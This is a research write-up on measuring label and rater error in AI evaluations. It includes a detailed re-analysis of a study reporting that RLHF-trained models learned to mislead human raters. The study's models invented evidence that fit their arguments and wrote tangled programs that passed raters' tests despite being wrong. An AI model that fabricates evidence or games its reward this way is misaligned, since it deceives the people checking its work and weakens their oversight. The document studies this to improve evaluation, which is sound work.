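Response sets can hide rater errors if labellers are too generous about which labels they accept. When both labels count as acceptable, no verdict on that output can be wrong. A rater who flips a coin would be wrong on 40% of outputs if 20% of them allowed both labels, but on only 25% if half of them did. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating error rates only over outputs with one defensible label and reporting the others separately. They also need to decide how many experts must mark a label before it counts as defensible, and this threshold can change the measured error rate.

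### Scoring against all the expert labels

Another approach is to keep the experts' labels as a distribution and compare it with the distribution of the raters' verdicts. If 60% of experts and 60% of raters accept an output, the difference is zero. If 60% of experts but all the raters accept it, the difference is 40 percentage points, which suggests that the raters are missing or ignoring an objection that many experts take seriously.

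Checking whether raters agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other is not enough. If 60% of experts accept an output and 40% object to it, raters who all accept it will agree with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, while two experts will agree only 52% of the time. The raters would seem more reliable than the experts, although none of them raised the objection. For ratings that depend on perception, Elangovan and colleagues instead propose a measure based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

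Measuring the distribution for each output takes many labels. If experts split 60/40 on whether to accept an output, a sample of ten gives the share who accept it with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 people per sentence before the overall pattern of labels stabilised, and they expect the number to vary with the task.

Measuring the perception gap takes far fewer labels because it requires only the experts' average acceptance rate. One label per output from a randomly chosen expert is enough to estimate that rate, provided there are enough outputs. In the example where the gap seemed to grow from 8 points to 20, this method would give a gap of about zero both times. A majority vote of a large panel would take more labels and would again make the gap appear to grow, because it treats an output that 40% of experts accept as if none did.

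However, scoring against a distribution of labels doesn't separate opinions from mistakes, so researchers still miss errors that experts and raters share. Experts should at least correct any factual errors they find before researchers treat the remaining disagreement as legitimate.

### Narrowing the question

Sometimes the best remedy is a rubric, a set of written criteria for raters and experts to apply. People asked "Is this a good answer?" can disagree because they prefer different lengths and formats, which is mostly not a problem if they are asked "Does every cited source exist, and does it support the claim?" The narrower question is usually better for studying whether a model misleads people, because preferring a long answer is different from being misled by it.

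The right way to narrow a question depends on why it is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the instruction lacks the context to tell what someone meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. Adding context can help with ambiguity, and defining the concept can help with vagueness.

More context can increase disagreement. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, the variance of people's ratings was 0.34 when they saw only a pair of words, 0.41 when they saw full sentences, and 0.56 when they saw a paragraph. People generally agreed that "boating" may or may not involve picnicking, but split into two groups after reading about boating on a particular canal. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the extra variance, but it is less likely to explain why ratings split into separate clusters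 more often for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

A rubric is particularly useful when people are answering different questions without realising it. Aroyo and Welty asked medical experts and crowdworkers which relation a sentence expressed between haemophilia and a joint disease. The sentence said only that a physician had first identified "the relationship" between them. The experts marked it as "causes" because they knew that one causes the other, while the crowdworkers read the sentence literally and marked no relation. Researchers who check an AI summary against its source could have the same problem, since a claim can be true without appearing in the source. The instructions should specify whether to judge if a claim is true or if it appears in the source.

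A rubric can produce agreement by making people give answers they don't believe. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality. One of their examples is a sentence about Monica Lewinsky, who "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Under a labelling project's official guidelines, annotators had to treat locations as fixed, so the required label placed her in the capital, though the sentence suggests that she had left. An annotator who read the sentence correctly and ignored the rule would have been marked wrong.

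## Planted errors, baselines and statistical corrections

Better rules help when people disagree about what counts as a good output, but not when the question is clear and the gold labels are unreliable. In that case, researchers can plant errors so that they know which outputs are wrong, measure how often their judges reject work known to be good, or recheck a random sample of labels and correct the results for the mistakes they find.

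### Planting errors

To plant an error, a researcher takes an output that is probably correct and changes one thing. In a chatbot's summary of a train timetable, for example, the researcher might change the time of the last train from 22:40 to 23:40. The researcher records the change and confirms that it makes the output wrong. Changing "fewer than 10 passengers" to "at most 9 passengers" would not make it wrong, because the two phrases mean the same thing. Raters then judge a mix of altered and unaltered outputs without knowing which are altered. Every altered output is incorrect, so the share of them that raters accept is the raters' false positive rate for planted errors.

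In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), contractors wrote misleading summaries of stories and articles. Each summary was supposed to contain a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice, and its writer described the flaw. Other contractors then listed as many problems as they could, with no time limit, and the writer checked whether they had found the intended one. They found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% when they also saw eight criticisms from a language model. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

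Unaided readers may have approved fewer than 73% of the misleading summaries, because a reader who missed the intended flaw may have rejected the summary for a different reason. A study that plants errors should therefore record both the verdict and the reason for it.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. They also ran an AI critic on the altered program. The researchers asked them to keep only bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The researchers also trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly at this, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

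A second group of contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the programs. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each but caught substantially fewer planted bugs than either of the two AI critics. The researchers blamed this mainly on short reviews, and secondarily on the reviewers' unfamiliarity with particular software libraries.

A description of the planted bug also makes later judgements more consistent. When contractors compared two reviews of the same program, they often disagreed about which was better if the program was an ordinary one with a low rating. They agreed more often if it contained a planted bug and they could read its description, and most often on whether a review mentioned that bug. Describing the bug probably matters more than planting it, so researchers could get some of the same benefit by writing down the exact fault in a naturally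 incorrect output.

### Noticing an error and naming it

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions that experts had checked. Some of the flaws were planted, and others were mistakes that AI models had made on their own. The researchers scored people and models on whether they could tell that a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the flaw.

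Human experts found it harder to identify the flaw in an argument than to tell that the argument was unsound. On arguments about whether a program worked, they had an F1 score of 0.89 for telling sound arguments from unsound ones, but named the right problem in only 60% of the unsound ones. When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, they named the problem 26% of the time.

On a set of medical questions, one clinician scored 0.55 for telling correct solutions from flawed ones and identified 34% of the errors. Calling every solution correct would have scored 0.44. Faulty gold labels probably explain little of the clinician's low score, because the best AI model scored 0.94 against the same labels.

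Raters who know that a solution is wrong may still disagree about where it goes wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the correct and flawed versions of difficult science solutions and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's in 79% of cases. A Claude model judged the matches, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes. A study that counts only exact matches with the planted error could therefore overstate how much raters miss.

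### What planted errors leave out

How often raters miss planted errors depends on how hard the planters tried to fool them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than natural bugs from ChatGPT's programs. But a contractor had already caught those natural bugs. The comparison left out natural bugs that nobody noticed, which matter most in a study of how people are misled, so it doesn't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones in general.

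Planted errors can also differ in kind from natural ones. The AI critic trained mostly on planted bugs learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Raters who practise on planted errors could develop the same habit.

Planted errors can't show whether training has made a model's own mistakes harder to spot, so researchers still have to label its natural outputs. If raters miss 30% of planted errors both before and after the model is trained, their general skill at finding errors may not have changed, but the model's own mistakes could still have become subtler. Planting similar errors in outputs from before and after training can show whether the trained model's style distracts raters.

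The unaltered outputs may also contain errors. A second contractor, rerating ChatGPT answers that a first had called "flawless", found serious fault with 6% of them. Separately, contractors reviewed "flawless" answers in which an AI critic claimed to have found a problem, and agreed that the problem was serious in 24% of them. This higher figure applies only to answers the critic had objected to, and reading its objection first may have anchored some contractors. Saunders and colleagues' readers also found valid problems in the misleading summaries beyond those the writers had planned.

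Suppose raters accept 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, and 10% of the unaltered outputs contain a natural error. The raters will accept 84% of the unaltered outputs, and a researcher who assumes that all of these outputs are correct will overestimate how strict the raters are. Natural errors don't distort the false positive rate for planted errors in this way, because an output with a planted error is incorrect whether or not it has other faults. But a rater who rejects it for a natural error may seem to have spotted the planted one.

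### Measuring a baseline with known good work

Judges also make mistakes about good outputs, and researchers can measure how often by giving them work that has already met the standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this method in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) to check the automated tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects, the people who decide which changes go into a project, whether they would accept 296 AI-written patches (code changes).

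The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them who had written any patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR used this figure as a baseline:

adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. On average over five models, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share maintainers accepted, and the adjustment reduced this difference to 24.2 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 34%.

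The adjustment assumes that all the human patches were good enough, so the maintainers were wrong to reject 32% of them. This is plausible because the maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjustment also assumes that they wrongly reject good AI patches at the same rate. If they accepted some of the old human patches because they recognised them, the baseline is too high and the adjusted difference too large. If they accepted some AI patches that they should have rejected, the adjusted difference is too small.

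METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, the true baseline acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted difference between about 15 and 29 points. The baseline would have to be about 40% for the difference to disappear. So maintainers' inconsistency is unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the size of the difference is much less certain.

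METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that were too strict, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and the maintainers found valid patches for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 18%, and METR hadn't chosen the patches at random. Correcting for the observed rate made little difference to the results.

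Researchers can measure the error rates of both raters and gold labellers by giving them outputs known to be good and outputs with planted errors. A gold labeller's false-fail rate (β) is the share of good outputs they fail, and their false-pass rate (α) is the share of outputs with planted errors they pass. Researchers can use these rates to correct their results, provided the gold labellers treat the test items as they treat ordinary outputs.

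### Correcting the results with an audit

A more direct way to estimate α and β is to audit the gold labels. The researchers draw a random sample of outputs and have each one labelled again by a stronger procedure, such as a careful panel with access to better sources. Correct outputs that the gold label accepts and incorrect ones that it wrongly accepts together make up its pass rate:

P(G = 1) = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α

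Solving for the true share of correct outputs gives

π = (P(G = 1) − α) / (1 − α − β)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening. If the gold label passes 58% of outputs and α and β are both 10%, then π is (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80, or 60%. METR's adjustment uses the same formula with α = 0 and β = 32%.

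The rater's false positive rate needs a different correction. If the rater's errors are independent of the gold label's, and w is again the share of rejected outputs that are really correct, then

f = (measured rate − wt) / (1 − w)

In the earlier example of a stronger model, raters appeared to accept 48.6% of incorrect outputs, w was 31% and t was 90%. The formula gives (0.486 − 0.31 × 0.90)/0.69 = 0.30, which is the true rate.

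This correction is sensitive to the independence assumption. If a shared dislike of untidy answers led raters to accept only 70% of the false fails instead of 90%, a measured rate of 48.6% would correspond to a true rate of 39%, and the formula would overcorrect. Researchers can avoid the assumption by looking at the raters' verdicts on the audited outputs. If an audit of 100 rejections finds that 69 are truly incorrect and the raters accepted 21 of those, f is about 30% among the gold label's correct rejections, regardless of how the errors are related. This estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 11 points, because it uses only 69 outputs. A full estimate of f also requires auditing outputs that the gold label accepts, because this calculation omits any incorrect outputs among them.

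### How uncertain an audit is

Estimates of w from small audits are imprecise. If an audit of 50 rejected outputs finds that 5 are correct, the best estimate of w is 10%, but the true value could be from about 3% to 22%. If the measured false positive rate is 36% and t is 90%, the corrected rate is 30%, but it could be as low as 21% or as high as 34% from the audit's uncertainty alone. An audit of 500 rejected outputs with the same share of errors would narrow the range for w to between 7.5% and 13%.

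Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines the uncertainty from the main dataset with the uncertainty from the audit. With n outputs in the main dataset, and m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct outputs in the audit, the variance of the corrected π is approximately

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − π)²α(1 − α)/m₀ + π²β(1 − β)/m₁] / (1 − α − β)²

where P is the gold label's pass rate. (The margin of error is about twice the square root of this.) In the example with a 58% pass rate, suppose the main dataset has 2,000 outputs and the audit has 50 of each kind. The corrected figure of 60% has a margin of about 8 points. If the researchers had treated the audited error rates as exact, they would have reported a margin of 2.7 points.

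More gold labels would barely reduce the uncertainty here, because nearly all of it comes from the audit. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, perhaps ten outputs of each kind, and then auditing more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Here that would be correct outputs, since they are more common and the two error rates are equal.

The denominator, 1 − α − β, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels that are no better than guessing. An error of 1 point in the numerator changes the result by 1.25 points when J is 0.8 and by 5 points when J is 0.2. Correcting for very poor labels can therefore give a less accurate result than making no correction.

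### Reusing one audit for two models

Auditing is expensive, so a researcher who compares a model before and after training might audit only the older model's outputs and apply the judge's error rates from that audit to both. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the case where the errors also depend on which model wrote the output.

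Reusing an audit of the gold labels after training changes a model's outputs can make an improvement look like a decline. In a hypothetical example, training raises the share of correct outputs from 50% to 55%. The gold labels' false pass rate stays at 20%, but their false fail rate rises from 20% to 30% because the trained model uses an unfamiliar format.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
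| True share correct | 50% | 55% |
| Share that the gold label passes | 50% | 47.5% |
| Corrected with the audit from before training | 50% | 45.8% |
| Corrected with a separate audit of each model | 50% | 55% |

The uncorrected labels show a fall of 2.5 points, and reusing the audit increases it to 4.2 points. The measured perception gap would appear to grow for the same reason.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in a real comparison of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. The AI judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction that shared one audit between the models gave a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was actually positive. The corrections worked better on mathematics questions, where the judge's J was 0.40 and 0.52. In simulations where J differed by 0.3 between two models, the shared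 correction was more biased than no correction.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its margin of error. This removes much of the saving because each model must be audited. Even a similar J isn't enough to make it safe to reuse one model's error rates for another. If α is 10% and β is 30% for one model, and α is 30% and β is 10% for the other, J is 0.6 for both. But applying the first model's rates to the second would turn a true correctness rate of 50% into an estimate of 83%. Researchers should therefore compare α and β directly.

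### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines a small audit with many cheap labels, but it doesn't require α or β. It starts with the auditors' results on a random sample and uses the gold labels to correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set. Suppose 58% of 2,000 outputs pass under the gold labels. Researchers audit a random 200, and the auditors find 57% of them correct, while 54% pass under the gold labels. The gold-label pass rate is 4 points lower in the sample than in the full set, so the sample probably contains too few good outputs. Adding those 4 points to the auditors' 57% gives an estimate of 61%.

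A refined version, PPI++, adds only a fraction λ of the difference:

estimate = auditors' share correct + λ × (pass rate in the full set − pass rate in the sample)

Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. λ is large when the gold labels closely follow the auditors' labels, and close to 0 when the gold labels are nearly random, so that the estimate relies on the audit alone. PPI++ therefore works better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when labels are poor. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about 95% of the time, even with weak judges.

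The method can also estimate a rater's false positive rate by dividing the estimated share of outputs that are both incorrect and approved by the estimated share that are incorrect. In a large audit, mistakes shared by the rater and the gold label don't bias the result much, because the auditors see those mistakes too. However, the auditors must be right, and the sample must be drawn at random from the outputs under study. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased when the audited outputs differ in makeup from the rest, so a comparison of two models generally needs an audit of each.

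### Estimating errors from agreement alone

Latent class models try to estimate error rates without an audit. They treat no judge's labels as the truth and find the error rates that best explain how often the judges agree. Dawid and Skene (1979) used this approach to estimate individual observers' error rates from repeated assessments of the same patients. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two groups with different rates of disease. For AI outputs, the groups could be the outputs of a weak and a strong model, and the tests could be the rater and the gold label. Each group provides three independent figures, which gives six equations for six unknowns: the two models' accuracies and α, β, f and t. But the method assumes that the error rates are the same in both groups, so researchers can't use it to test whether f rose after training. It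 also assumes that the rater and the gold label make errors independently. If both accept an incorrect answer, the method can't distinguish it from a correct one, so shared mistakes make both seem more accurate than they are, however many outputs researchers collect.

### How wrong the labels would have to be

When researchers can't pin down the label error, they can calculate how large it would have to be to remove their finding. This is a form of sensitivity analysis. Suppose the raters' false positive rate is 30% before training, with reliable gold labels, and the measured rate after training is 42%. The next table gives the true rate after training under different assumptions about the gold labels' rejections:

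| Rejected outputs that are really correct (w) | Raters accept 60% of them | Raters accept 90% of them | Raters accept all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 39% | 39% |
| 10% | 40% | 37% | 36% |
| 20% | 38% | 30% | 28% |
| 30% | 34% | 21% | 17% |

If raters accept 90% of the false fails, the increase disappears when w, the share of rejections that are false fails, reaches 20%. An audit that finds 5 false fails in 50 rejections can't rule this out, because w could be as high as 22%. Finding 20 in 200 would rule it out, because the upper limit on w falls to about 15%.

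The same calculation works for the perception gap. In the earlier example, where the trained model wrote "0.5" and the answer key had "1/2", a 20-point rise in false fails made the gap appear to grow by 10 points. Researchers who measure growth of that size can therefore check whether the trained model changed its answer format.

When a study finds no change, researchers need the opposite calculation, which estimates how large an increase errors in the gold labels could hide. Suppose the measured false positive rate is 10% both before and after training. If the gold labels marked 15% of incorrect outputs as correct after training, and the raters accepted all of those, the true rate after training would be 23.5%. Before reporting that raters had not become easier to fool, the researchers would have to audit outputs that both the raters and the gold labels accepted, to show that shared errors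 on that scale are unlikely.

METR's evidence that tests are more lenient than maintainers is much stronger than its evidence that the difference is growing. METR found that the adjusted difference between test results and maintainers' decisions grew by 9.6 points a year as newer models came out. When it included only models that had been the best available at their release, the average difference was still 20.6 points, but its growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

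## A worked case: did training make a model better at misleading raters?

Wen and colleagues measured raters before and after RLHF and published enough detail for others to run these calculations. Their experiment shows that ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot only if the gold labels are accurate enough to support the measured rise in rater error and the training resembles what developers normally do. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training did not resemble normal practice. They posted their critique in December 2025, and a later version became a blog post for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

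### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options for each question, the answer in the key and the most tempting wrong one. A model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The rater saw the question, the passage, both options and the model's output, and had three minutes to decide which option was right.

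In the programming task, models wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they made up. The gold label was "correct" if the program passed all of the problem's unit tests (an average of 34 per problem).

Both tasks started from small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers first trained these models to imitate good examples, then applied RLHF in three separate runs, two for reading and one for programming. One reading run used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had collected these verdicts for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The other reading run used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena,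 a website where users compare two AI responses.

Too few human verdicts on programs were available to train a reward model, so in the programming run a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in its APPS suite. This rule was meant to imitate raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters did with each other (0.63) and better than the full test suite did (0.49).

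Wen and colleagues hired 45 raters for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a training phase, including some who simply agreed with the model. This left 35 freelancers for reading, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for programming. These raters didn't know which model had produced an output and never saw the same question twice.

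Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how sure they said they were. A programming rater with no idea of the answer would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by choosing "unsure", so the confidence ratings are weak evidence of what raters believed. Wen and colleagues warn about this. But the payment rules were the same for both models and didn't favour approval over rejection.

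### What happened to the raters' error rates

The researchers sampled 250 questions per dataset. On 200 of these, the models from before and after training were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, only one model was right. They then weighted the answers to represent the full set of questions, except for the false positive rate, because they calculated it only on questions that both models got wrong.

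| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Overall rater error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rater false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. With the general reward, for example, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, according to Chandna and colleagues.

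The rises in the false positive rate are large but imprecisely measured. If about 100 questions in each comparison had two wrong answers, and one rater judged each answer, each rise has a margin of error of about 13 points. The rise for programs could then be anywhere from 5 to 32 points. Still, between 71% and 76% of the reading raters and 90% of the programming raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs. Reading raters used their full three minutes for both models, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters hadn't become lazier.

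The outputs had changed in ways that could explain the errors. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the evidence it invented fitted its argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so raters relied more on tests. Its incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first.

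The table also allows a rough estimate of how raters' acceptance of correct outputs changed. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the change in approval is the increase in wrong acceptances minus the increase in wrong rejections, and the change in overall error is their sum. On that assumption, wrong acceptances rose by 10.8 points and wrong rejections by 4.8 with the task-specific reward, both as shares of all outputs. Since about half of the outputs were correct, raters became roughly 10 points less likely to accept a correct answer. With the general reward, they became about 2 points more likely to accept one.

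### Where the reading labels came from

For *QuALITY* (2021), Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired writers to read each passage in full and write questions about it. Three to five other people then read the passage without a time limit and answered the questions, and the majority answer became the key. The original writer's answer didn't count as a vote, even to break a tie, and it differed from the key on 274 of 7,620 questions, or 3.6%. The researchers dropped questions without a majority answer and questions that most readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737.

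They also tested the key on 367 questions with three new readers each. The new readers' majority matched the key on 93.5% of all questions and 97.0% of easy ones, but only 89.1% of hard ones. (A question was hard if most people who had only 45 seconds with the passage got it wrong.)

The 6.5% disagreement includes mistakes by the new readers as well as errors in the key, so it isn't the key's error rate. If the new readers were as reliable as the original ones and made different mistakes, the key would be wrong on only about 3% of questions. But the disagreement doesn't include questions that misled both groups in the same way. The sample of hard questions is also small, probably around 160, so the true disagreement on them could be as high as 17%.

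*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provides a second check. In its experiment, two people who had read a QuALITY story argued for different answers, and a judge who hadn't read it chose between them. Afterwards, the debaters rated the answer in the key as wrong or probably wrong 3% of the time, and as completely ambiguous another 10%. These were hard questions, but all of the original untimed readers had agreed on the answers. Wen and colleagues don't mention requiring unanimity, so their questions may have had more faulty keys.

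Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of judges' apparent mistakes in debates between people to a false assumption in the question or a plainly wrong answer key. When the judge heard from only one person, the figure was 4%. Each group had about 25 wrong verdicts, so these percentages represent three cases and one case, respectively.

Keeping only the most tempting wrong option makes errors in the answer key matter more. If the key is wrong, the option that tempted readers most is probably the right answer, so the right answer usually stays in the question but is marked wrong. If the alternative had been chosen at random, both remaining options would more often have been wrong.

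The readers who produced the answer key finished before either model wrote an argument, so a more persuasive model can't make the key less accurate. However, a rater and those readers could still misunderstand the same sentence in a story.

### How many keys would have to be wrong

When the key marks two models' answers to a two-option question wrong, both models must have chosen the same option. If the key is mistaken, it is therefore mistaken about both answers. So w, the share of rejected answers that are actually correct, is the same before and after training, and the measured rise in the false positive rate is again (1 − w)Δf + wΔt, where Δf is the change in how often raters accept wrong answers and Δt is the change in how often they accept right answers that the key rejects.

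Suppose training did not make raters any easier to fool, so Δf is zero. The whole rise then has to come from wΔt. Since Δt can't be more than 100 points, at least about 24% of these keys would have to be wrong to produce the measured rises of 24.1 and 23.5 points. The 24% figure assumes that raters rejected every mislabelled answer before training and accepted every one afterwards. If their acceptance of mislabelled answers rose by 50 points instead, about 48% of the keys would have to be wrong.

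The next table shows the true rise in the false positive rate, in percentage points, that would produce the measured 24.1 points under different assumptions:

| Share of these keys that are wrong (w) | Raters accept mislabelled answers as often as before | 20 points more often | 100 points more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| 7% | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| 13% | 28 | 25 | 13 |
| 25% | 32 | 25 | −1 |

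The 3% row covers the keys that the debaters thought were wrong, and the 13% row adds the ones they found ambiguous. The 7% row assumes the key is wrong whenever the new readers disagree with it. In all three rows, at least half of the measured rise remains, even in the last column. The scenario in that column is very unlikely, because raters' overall acceptance of correct answers changed by only about −10 to +2 points.

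In the first column, wrong keys actually hide part of the rise.

### Whether selection could have concentrated the wrong keys

The false positive rate covers only questions on which both models disagreed with the key. Selecting questions this way can pick out those with faulty keys, as probably happened with *Humanity's Last Exam*, but it finds many only if the models are usually right.

When the key to a two-option question is wrong, two models that are both marked wrong have both chosen the right answer. Faulty keys therefore become more common in the selected set only if the two models are both right more often than they are both wrong. The difference between these rates is the sum of the models' accuracies minus 100%. With accuracies of 52% and 50%, it is only 2 points.

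Suppose both models are right on 26% of questions and both are wrong on 24%, and that they do just as well on questions with faulty keys as on the rest. Suppose also that 10.9% of all keys are wrong, a figure that counts every disagreement on hard questions as an error in the key. Then 11.7% of the keys in the selected set are wrong. For that share to reach 23.5%, both models would have to be right about 2.5 times as often as both were wrong.

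Chandna and colleagues found another reason to expect little selection. When they ran the published pre-RLHF reading model, it answered "B" on 88.5% of questions, so it wasn't finding many right answers that the key missed.

The overall error rate also supports a real increase. On two-option questions, a wrong key turns a right verdict into an error and the reverse, so key errors unrelated to the rater's pull the measured error rate towards 50%. They can't push it past 50%. With the task-specific reward, raters went from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. If 7% of the keys were wrong in this unrelated way, the true figures would be about 42% and 60%, a slightly larger rise than the measured one. (With 250 questions, the margin of error on 58.5% is at least 6 points, so raters may not have been much worse than a coin flip.)

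Mistakes shared by the key and the raters could hide only a little of the effect. If the key marked 7% of the trained model's incorrect answers as correct, and the raters accepted all of those, the actual false positive rate after training would be 67.5% instead of 65.1%.

The reading labels don't capture invented evidence for correct answers. An answer counts as correct if the model chose the right option, even if the model made up a quotation to support it. If a rater believed the quotation and marked the answer correct, the study would record no error, even though the rater had been misled about the evidence.

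### Labels for the programs

The programs need a separate analysis because two models can fail the same problem with very different programs. One program might be incorrect while the tests wrongly reject the other, so w can change with training.

False fails could explain the whole rise only if w changed a great deal. If raters accept 25% of incorrect programs and 85% of correct ones both before and after training, w would have to rise from about 8% to 38% to produce the measured rates of 29.6% and 47.9%. When Chandna and colleagues tested the published programming model from before RLHF, about 35% of its programs passed, similar to the original figure. If roughly 35% of programs passed both before and after, and w was the same for all failing programs, true correctness would have risen from about 40% to 60% with almost no improvement in the pass rate. That is hard to believe, because the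 model was rewarded only for passing two easy tests.

Some faults in the tests also affect both models equally. For example, a suite that rejects every correct solution to a problem does so whichever model wrote them. And at least some of the trained model's failures were clear. In two examples from Wen and colleagues, its programs passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but all of the tests that the rater wrote. A low score alone doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because a correct program with a minor formatting difference could fail many tests. But there is more reason to suspect an unfair rejection when a program fails only one or two tests out of 34, and researchers could check those programs by hand first.

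False passes are a more plausible problem, and they would hide part of the effect. The two tests that supplied the training reward came from the same suite as the gold label, so training helped programs pass two of the tests they needed to count as correct, whether or not it taught the model to solve the problem. The raters' own tests were similar to those two, so the raters would probably approve an incorrect program that passed the suite this way. Their mistake would then be counted as a correct approval.

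As an invented example, suppose the test suite caught every incorrect program before training but missed 10% of them afterwards, and raters accepted 90% of those it missed. The true false positive rate after training would be about 52%, not the measured 47.9%, and it would have risen by about 22 points, not 18. Measured correctness after training would also be too high, so an unchanged score could hide a decline.

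The number of incorrect programs that passed the tests is unknown, and the 60% figure from the AlphaCode audit of APPS doesn't apply to one program per problem. Anyone who still has the programs could run them through stronger tests and recalculate the raters' error rates without hiring new raters.

The reading labels don't have this problem, because the reward models learned from people's verdicts and preferences instead of the key. So the reading results are stronger evidence that raters accepted more mistakes after training.

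### What the model could learn in training

The critique concerns how the models came to make those mistakes. Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, but when they repeated the reading run with the original code, the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter. They then found that the code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length, before giving it to the model.

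They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Although these labels came from an AI model, the figure is plausible. If each answer lay in a single sentence at a random point in the story, the first tenth would contain it about a tenth of the time. Many questions need more than one sentence, which would make that share smaller.

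The reward model was given even less information: the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but couldn't check a quotation or a plot detail. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could improve little except persuasiveness.

"Unanswerable" is slightly too strong, since a question and its options can contain clues. Pang and colleagues found that a model that hadn't seen the passage correctly answered 43.3% of the four-option questions, compared with 25% for guessing. But the passage is a much better source, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would normally provide it.

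Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

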